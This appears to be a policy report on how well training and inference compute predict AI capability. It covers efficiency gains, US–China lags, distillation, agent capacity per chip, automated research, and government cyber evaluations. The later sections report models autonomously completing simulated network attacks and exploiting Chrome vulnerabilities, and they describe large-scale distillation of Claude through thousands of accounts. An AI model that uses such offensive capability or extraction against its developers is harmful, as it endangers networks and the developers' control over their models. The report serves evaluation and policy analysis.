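The evidence for this conclusion has a large gap. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests of whether a method still helps in large models. He also had to exclude innovations that closed developers keep secret. OpenAI spent most of its research compute in 2024 on experiments. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer.

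Both findings can be true if a good idea takes little compute to try but a lot to prove at scale. The compute needed to try an idea is also growing. Among innovations in Barnett's sample that needed significant training, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of what DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

### Unpublished methods at the frontier

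Estimating an efficiency rate requires models whose training compute and results are both known. Epoch AI's 2026 table gives ECI scores for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, but not their training compute. It does give training compute for Kimi K2.5, whose developer released the model's parameters. Recent efficiency estimates therefore mostly describe developers that publish their methods, and many of those developers are behind the frontier.

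When frontier developers published their work, their methods spread quickly, so an average rate of efficiency improvement fit all of them reasonably well. Now a leader may have methods that outsiders won't learn about for a year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that leader's effective compute is six times what outsiders would calculate from public methods. With a six-month lead, the error would be about 2.4-fold, or 1.7-fold if efficiency improves threefold a year.

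An error of this size is larger than most of the differences in compute among the five largest developers. One sign of such an error is a model that scores well above what its compute and public methods would predict. A high score could also mean that the compute estimate is too low, that the developer distilled another model, or that the developer trained the model specifically for the tests.

### Comparing developers with similar compute

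Compute also predicts capability less well when all the developers in the comparison have similar amounts. As an illustration, suppose that a developer's capability equals the base-10 logarithm of its compute plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variation stands for differences in methods, data and skill, and 0.3 corresponds to a factor of two in effective compute. The share of differences in capability that compute explains is

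s² / (s² + 0.3²)

where s is the standard deviation of log compute across the developers. In a group that ranges from academic laboratories to the largest companies, s might be 1, and compute would explain 92% of the differences. For the five largest developers' total compute at the end of 2025, s was about 0.16, so compute would explain only 22%.

Compute is equally useful to each developer in both cases, but it varies less among the five, so differences in methods and skill matter relatively more. Under the same assumptions, a developer with ten times its rival's compute would have the better model 99% of the time. The figure falls to 76% for a developer with twice as much, and to 54% for one with 10% more, which was OpenAI's estimated lead over Google DeepMind.

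The assumption of 0.3 probably makes compute look like a better predictor of capability than it is. It corresponds to less than 3 ECI points, but Llama 4 Scout and the Qwen3 model differed by 15 points at almost the same compute. Four months of average progress in methods explains only about 2 of those points.

The models' actual scores were also close together. The next table shows the scores Epoch AI measured in May 2026 for leading models from four of the five developers, ordered by each developer's estimated compute at the end of 2025.

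| Developer | Model | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | 155.4–165.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |

The scores are in the same order as the compute, but the intervals overlap almost completely, and Google and Anthropic are less than half a point apart. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores. Anthropic's rise is consistent with compute as a predictor, because Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's compute spending was growing faster than OpenAI's. With so few developers and such small gaps, neither ranking is strong evidence for or against the method.

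### What capability lags imply about compute

Comparing the frontier with developers further behind is a better test because the differences in compute are larger. Epoch AI measures China's lag behind the United States by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding when the best American model was last no better. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

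A similar comparison found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, with an average gap of 8 ECI points. An open model counts as having caught up if it is plausibly as good as the earlier closed one. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. According to NDTV, research by the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for leading Chinese open-weight models, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

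Ho and colleagues' figures can be used to convert a compute advantage into a predicted lag. If both sides use equally good methods, having ten times as much compute gives a lead of 0.39 units of capability. The frontier advances 0.55 units a year, so the side with less compute would be about eight months behind.

Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74% of high-end AI compute and China 14%. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States would have 21 to 49 times China's share of the compute produced in 2026 if no chips reached China through exports or smuggling.

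| Compute advantage | Predicted lag | Range across the three Llama families |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3× (national shares) | 6 months | 4–7 months |
| 10× (companies) | 8 months | 6–10 months |
| 21× (2026 production, low estimate) | 11 months | 8–13 months |
| 49× (2026 production, high estimate) | 14 months | 10–17 months |

The observed average of seven months fits the first two rows, so compute predicts the lag reasonably well. But because capability depends on the logarithm of compute, a seven-month lag is consistent with a compute advantage of 5-fold to about 15-fold. An analyst therefore can't use the lag to tell which estimate of China's compute is right.

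Individual projects may also be a better unit of comparison than countries. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the compute in a single project is what counts. It puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. If China combined more of its chips in one project, its lag could shrink even if national totals stayed the same.

Comparing only the best models can also hide the effects of a compute shortage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than individual training runs. A country with few chips can still concentrate enough of them to train one good model, but that leaves fewer for experiments, other developers and users.

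The lags in the ECI data are probably too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and the index can only include models with enough published results.

### Distillation between rivals

A follower can reduce its need for compute by training on a leader's outputs, a method called distillation. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with Claude. Anthropic considered these interactions attempts at distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls such large-scale extraction "adversarial distillation" when it relies on unauthorised access and benefits a foreign adversary.

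The alleged amount of data would be large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil its R1 reasoning model into several smaller ones, though it was using its own model's answers rather than a rival's.

Those smaller models show how quickly distillation loses its effect as the student shrinks:

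| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Savings on a single test can be far larger, which is one reason to distrust claims based on one score.

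GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking show how an analyst might look for such a saving. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 16 times as much training compute:

1. With equally good methods, a 16-fold advantage is worth about 11 ECI points.
2. Moonshot released its model three months later, and average progress in methods over that time is worth about 2 points. GPT-5 should therefore have been 9 points ahead.
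3. It was only 5 points ahead. The remaining 4 points correspond to a threefold saving in compute.

Distillation could explain this saving, but so could better methods or training aimed at the tests. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and if the true figure were a third as large, there would be no saving.

The same method gives a rough idea of how much distillation could shorten the lead from a 16-fold advantage.

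| Saving from distillation | Remaining advantage | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16× | 10 months |
| 2× | 8× | 8 months |
| 4× | 4× | 5 months |
| 6× | 2.7× | 4 months |

A fourfold saving halves the lead from a sixteenfold compute advantage, because 4 is halfway between 1 and 16 on a logarithmic scale. The halved lead is close to the lag of four to six months between open and closed models in 2026. But a fourfold compute advantage without any distillation would produce the same lag, so the lag alone isn't enough to determine how much followers depend on distillation.

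Researchers disagree about how much distillation helps. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that training on a teacher model's outputs doesn't always improve the student, and that reinforcement learning may not benefit from distillation. Epoch AI also expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning ability, which requires compute.

Distillation also requires access to the leader's model. When only a few firms have models worth copying, their decisions about whom to serve partly determine how quickly others catch up. If a leader used its best model internally for six months before selling access, followers could not begin distilling it until its release, and Epoch AI assumes that a new training run might take another three months. Before the release, public ECI scores would understate the gap.

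## Counting the compute that runs models

A developer trains a model once, but every later use of it also takes compute. How much compute a user applies to a task affects how well the model does it, so the same trained model can produce very different results. The supply of chips also limits how many tasks the model can work on at the same time.

### Better answers or more copies

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer and about 10¹⁶ for 100,000 tokens of reasoning, assuming two operations per active parameter for each token. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish between having a model reason for longer and having it make many separate attempts. Their theory reproduces an experimental finding that accuracy rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in inference compute.

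Running a model many times on the same problem helps most when there is a way to pick out the right answer. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. When the answer is a program or a proof that software can check, the user gets the full 81% success rate. Without such a check, the user may not be able to tell which of the 16 answers is right.

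Models can also use tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra wrote its own programs to play unfamiliar games, including a program that found routes through a maze. Such programs can run on ordinary processors, which a count of AI chips leaves out.

A developer can instead use its chips to run more copies of the model. A million copies of V4-Pro, each writing 35 tokens a second, would use as much compute in about 33 days as the model's pre-training did. If each copy reasons ten times as long about every task, the same chips can handle about a tenth as many tasks. An analyst therefore needs to know both the total inference compute and how much goes into each task.

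### Inference after training and during training

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that developers now improve their models less by enlarging pre-training and more by using extra inference. How this shift affects compute estimates depends on whether developers use the extra inference during or after training.

Users can get better results from a model by using more compute for inference, but this doesn't change the model's training total, so the compute thresholds in current laws would not reflect the improvement. The extra compute also limits how widely the model can be used. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference per task, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. Ord points out that the first AI systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people.

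The same reasoning applies to stolen models. A thief who wants to run a model for millions of customers still has to pay for the inference, so the theft saves less. But someone who needs only a few answers, for example about chemical weapons, can afford to spend heavily on each one. Ord therefore expects more models to reach a dangerous level for that kind of user.

Developers can have a model reason at length and then train a model on the results. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 this way to train its successor, o3. Developers can repeat the process. Once the model has learned to quickly give answers it previously reached slowly, it can reason at length again from a better starting point. This inference affects the finished parameters, so its compute belongs in the training total, although the usual estimates omit it. Ord thinks the process could speed up progress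 while leaving outsiders with less information about the best models.

Ord does not claim to know which use will dominate. His analysis of inference after training assumes that models stay near GPT-5's level or improve slowly. He cites Grok 4 as evidence, since its post-training used about 10²⁶ FLOP without much apparent gain, but he calls this evidence inconclusive. Grok 4 was also probably inefficient for its size, so its results may not apply to other models.

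### Adding training and inference compute

An analyst could try to combine the two in one measure by adding their logarithms:

capability = a × log₁₀(training compute) + b × log₁₀(inference compute per task) + c

The weight a is the gain from ten times the training compute, b is the gain from ten times the inference compute, and c covers everything else. Ord cites a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI that ten times the inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, which puts b between about half of a and equal to a. If ten times the training compute adds 9 ECI points, as in the previous section, ten times the inference compute would add 4 to 9 points.

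That range is too wide for most comparisons. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference compute would count as anything from 9 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The gains also often level off after inference compute grows by a few orders of magnitude, so a fixed b would overstate the effect of very large increases.

To set the weights, researchers would need to test models with different training compute at the same inference budget, then test each model at several budgets. They would need separate tests for each kind of task, because Ord expects inference to help most where software can check the answer. They would also need to know the number of operations used to produce each answer, but outsiders usually see only tokens and prices.

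Even with this data, a simple sum may be the wrong formula. Reasoning training makes later inference more valuable, so b depends on how the developer spent its training compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues model training and inference together for this reason.

### One training run with two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 test on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The test consists of games whose rules the player has to work out, and the score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. Training compute was the same for both results. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it remembers between moves.

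| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

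The two headline scores also used different effort settings. At maximum effort the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, and at high effort they are 54.8% and 99.9%.

With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's private reasoning between requests and summarised long conversations, a step called compaction. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two problems the official harness had caused for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth.

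Astra's better scores did not come from more inference. On games it solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Within each harness, maximum effort was also the cheapest setting, presumably because better planning saved moves. Fitting the formula above to these results, with cost as a stand-in for inference compute, would give a negative b. Estimating Astra's training compute from its score would give a different answer for each harness, even though both ran the same model.

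The standard harness is more useful for comparing developers because every model gets the same minimal setup. The Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use Astra. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to all customers, provided testers report the settings and cost, but rejects harnesses built for the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a common mistake, which is to compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

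### Why peak speed is a poor measure

H100e measures chips by how much arithmetic they can do, but running a model often depends more on how quickly they can move data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) divides the work into two stages. Chips first process all the input tokens at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They then generate the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters from memory again for each new token.

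An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. That is about 590 operations for every byte. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte and needs only two operations for each token, so a chip generating text for one user would reach about 0.3% of its peak speed. Operators raise this by serving many users at once, since the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. At 8 bits, keeping the H100 fully busy would take about 300 users.

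Each user also adds to the memory load. The chips store intermediate results, called the KV cache, for all the text the model has read so far, so that they don't have to process it again. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, the cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. When the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps, the cache might cover 262,000 tokens and take about 9 gigabytes.

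Links between chips matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves room for the caches of about 15 agents running the model, or two per chip. A rack of 72 GB200s has 13.4 terabytes and fast links between all its chips, so it could hold about 1,400 agents, or 19 per chip. By this measure, a GB200 can hold as many agents as about ten H100s, though it counts as only 2.53 H100e. The calculation leaves no memory for anything besides parameters and caches, and operators can also spread a model over several H100 servers with slower connections between them.

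*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the balance between arithmetic and memory differs substantially from one use to another, for example between chatbots and agents that operate computers. No single number can therefore rank chips for every kind of inference.

### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a workload in which each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The estimate accounts for memory size and speed, links between chips, and support for less precise numbers.

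Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while compute grew 2.6-fold. These figures compare all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2026. Most of the difference between the two growth rates comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up 50% of peak compute but 73% of agent capacity.

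Given these shares, an H100e of Blackwell chips can run about 2.7 times as many agents as an H100e of other chips. A firm with 10% of the world's H100e, all in typical non-Blackwell chips, would have only about 5% of the world's agent capacity.

At 4.6-fold a year, capacity would grow a hundredfold in about three years, enough to offset the hundredfold increase in Ord's example. But Epoch AI expects growth to slow. In the index, a GB300, a newer Blackwell chip, counts as eight H200s, but the step to Nvidia's next generation is only about 2.2-fold.

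The index models hardware and ignores software differences. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. The growth rate of 4.6 would be too high if the error were larger for new chips than for old ones, but it wouldn't change if the error were the same for every chip.

### How many agents a fleet can run

Suppose a developer has 100,000 Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100e, slightly less than Colossus 1 has. It uses half of them to run agents based on a model like Kimi K2.6, and each agent writes 35 tokens a second. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the total output of the world's 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s for requests of different lengths, after adjusting its throughput model to match tests on real hardware. Dividing that output by the number of chips and then by 35 gives the number of agents each chip can run.

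| Input per request | World output (tokens per second) | Agents per chip | Agents on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 168 | 8.4 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 50 | 2.5 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 4 | 210,000 |

The answer varies 40-fold with the length of the input. The last row is probably too low for most agents because Epoch AI's model processes the whole input for every request, whereas agents can usually reuse the cache from their previous step.

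A benchmark gives a rough check on the table's figure of 2.5 million agents. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded programming sessions, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens, and adds agents until the system becomes too slow. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 at 30 tokens a second, which would mean about 2.9 million on the developer's 50,000 chips. The two figures are close, but this may be partly luck, because the test used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and allowed agents to reuse the cache.

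For the older H200, Nvidia reports only 1.4 agents per chip. This gives the GB300 a 41-fold advantage in this test, compared with eightfold in Epoch AI's index. The workloads differ. Nvidia also tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement. By Nvidia's figures, a fleet of H200s with the same H100e as the 50,000 Blackwells would run about 180,000 agents. If a GB300 is worth only eight H200s, the same fleet would run about 900,000.

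Estimates based on electricity need similar care. Nvidia's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt includes only the power drawn by the chips and their memory. When the power for servers and other equipment is included, a megawatt runs about 480 GB200s. At 57.5 agents per GB200, that is fewer than 28,000 agents.

Definitions of a single agent also vary. An agent can start others to handle parts of its task, and a benchmark described in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* counts the whole group as one session. An analyst who counted each agent separately could report several times as many agents on the same chips.

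### When chips do research

Automated research could make compute a more reliable guide to capability, whereas most of the complications so far make it a less reliable one. If a model can do the work of an AI researcher, a developer can turn chips directly into research labour. A tenth of the 50,000 chips would run 250,000 research agents with inputs of 25,000 tokens each, about three times as many agents as Meta has employees.

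The previous section treated differences in methods as random variation that compute doesn't explain. But if research agents find many of the new methods, the developer with more chips should also tend to have better methods. Its improved models would then be better at research, which could widen the gap further. Compute would therefore become a better indicator of capability, even among a few large developers.

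The size of this effect depends partly on experiments, which use the same chips. Barnett's trend implies that the median innovation in 2028 would require 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments. The first section's cluster of 20,000 H100s could finish one such set every two days, no matter how many agents proposed ideas. Many copies of one model may also propose the same ideas. Outsiders would also need to know how good the agents are, which is difficult if a developer uses its best model internally before releasing it.

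The developers' reports suggest that automation is increasing quickly. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

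Neither claim implies that research is going twice as fast. If AI had removed 26% of the work entirely and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require removing half of the work. The real speedup could be larger if Claude also sped up tasks that people still led, but the time people spend supervising and correcting the work it leads would reduce it.

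Evidence from outside the two companies supports a more cautious view. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

A lasting doubling in the rate of progress in methods should also show up in models' scores. Better methods have added about 7 ECI points a year and larger training runs about 6, so the total would rise from 13 points a year to 20. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's best score rose by 8 to 10 points, depending on the edition of the index. That is 12 to 15 points a year, close to the earlier rate. A later speed-up remains possible, because the period ends before most of the increase Anthropic reports and new methods take time to reach a released model.

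## Checking compute against cyber and biological weapon capability

Governments and developers also test models directly for weapon-relevant capability, mainly in cyber security and biology. If compute predicts this capability, models trained with more compute should score higher on these tests, both in general and among the few models at the frontier.

The simplest check would be to compare each model's training compute with its score on tests of cyber or biological weapon capability. That is possible for some open-weight models, but the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published their training compute. Analysts have to use release dates or general test scores instead of compute, or study open-weight models and assume that the leading closed models behave similarly.

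### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish the range.

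The table adds results from a joint assessment with AISI that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published in July. GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI.

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
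| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. This is weak evidence of improvement, because with ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before, so this result is better evidence of a real improvement.

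An analyst who estimated Mythos Preview's training compute from its parameters and pre-training tokens would get the same figure for both versions. Any difference between them came from later training, which this method doesn't count.

The scores also depend on inference compute. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. The Last Ones is easier than many real networks because it has no human defenders, its designers built in an attack path, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The lack of a penalty matters when interpreting Kimi K3's single success. At a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, but on a real network the failures might alert defenders long before the 22nd attempt.

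### Release dates as a stand-in

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a set of shorter tasks to measure how capability changes over time. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then calculated each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9-fold a year. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

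The compute in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year after GPT-4, which is close to 5.9. This similarity doesn't show that compute drove the improvement, because developers also improved their methods and data over these years, and any two quantities that grow quickly will look closely related when plotted against time. The figure for the largest runs is also a poor guide here, because most leading models used far less compute.

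The test also has few tasks hard enough to challenge the best models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The test can therefore show that Mythos Preview is far ahead of a model from 2024, but it provides little evidence about whether Mythos Preview is ahead of GPT-5.5.

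### General scores as a stand-in

An analyst could instead use general ECI scores to predict cyber capability, because models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between pairs in different categories.

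These correlations come from models of widely varying quality. If the frontier models' scores were spread only a quarter as widely as those of the whole group, while the differences between subjects stayed as large, a correlation of 0.68 would fall to about 0.23. ECI would still separate strong models from weak ones in cyber security, but it would be nearly useless for ranking the frontier models.

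A more basic problem is that the general ECI includes almost no cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI that adds 34 of them. Epoch AI scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it cannot show whether cyber capability is growing faster than general capability over the long run, though it can show when one model jumps ahead of the trend.

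Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. It used an earlier version of the Cyber ECI, based on about fifteen benchmarks. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Results for an early version of Mythos Preview had been very close to GPT-5.5's, which explains why some commentators who had seen only those results thought Anthropic was exaggerating.

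Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities and are less informative about how well it can find unknown ones. In May 2026, shortly after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may reflect extra inference rather than a better model. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Counts of discovered vulnerabilities therefore depend on both ability and spending, and an analyst needs to know what the search cost to separate the two.

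### What open-weight models show

Comparing two Chinese open-weight models comes close to a direct test of compute as a measure of cyber capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GLM-5.2 probably took less pre-training compute, because its predecessor, GLM-5, has only about 40 billion active parameters. If GLM-5.2 is the same size, Z.ai would have had to train it on about 40 trillion tokens to match DeepSeek's compute, more than the 33 trillion DeepSeek used.

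GLM-5.2 nevertheless did better. On AISI's short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, while V4-Pro matched the older Opus 4.5. The difference was larger on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even when it came out. GLM-5.2 was released about two months later, but average progress in methods over two months would add only about a third to effective compute. The comparison shows that ranking models by compute can put them in the wrong order when their totals are similar. A single pair of models can't refute the general relationship, however, and the comparison leaves out post-training, which may be where Z.ai gained its advantage.

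Analysts can also use open-weight models to express the cyber gap as a time lag. AISI puts the lag for the leading open-weight models at four to seven months. This range combines two results for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on cyber ranges. AISI gives the cyber ranges less weight because it has few of them.

A model's lag in cyber capability can differ from its general lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 but similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6 from February 2026, so its general lag was about six months and its cyber lag about four. In Epoch AI's data, the cyber lag is the longer one. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matches the cyber scores of closed models from six to seven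 months earlier, while the average general lag on the ECI is four months. Because the two sources use different tests and models, an analyst should not substitute the general lag for the cyber lag or assume that it will be consistently too long or too short.

Measuring a lag in months can also obscure a large gap in what models can do. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, about where Opus 4.6 had been five months earlier. The best US models had gained more than 12 steps in those five months, so Kimi K3 completed 11 or 12 fewer steps of the attack than they did.

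The difference is even sharper in the exploit test in CAISI's assessment, which gives models 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and awards partial credit for progress towards an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. Its partial-credit score alone might lead a reader to expect at least a few complete exploits.

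CAISI calls these findings preliminary. It estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from this one benchmark but used a larger set of tasks for the other models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Kimi K3 could have learned general skills from a leading model's answers but had few examples of advanced exploits to learn from. Neither government body has reported evidence for this explanation. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If that is true, Kimi K3's strong programming ability did not bring equally strong exploit development.

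The lag shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, although *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* (Duncan) notes that the United States still appeared to have a decisive advantage in chips. Like the general lag, the cyber lag is weak evidence of how many chips China has.

### Harder tests among the leaders

Once several models could finish The Last Ones, AISI needed a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

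GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model used about 73 million tokens. Processing that many with a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the first section's cluster of 20,000 H100s could do in just over a second. An attacker with access to the model would therefore need so little compute that counting its chips would give almost no indication of whether it could run such an attack.

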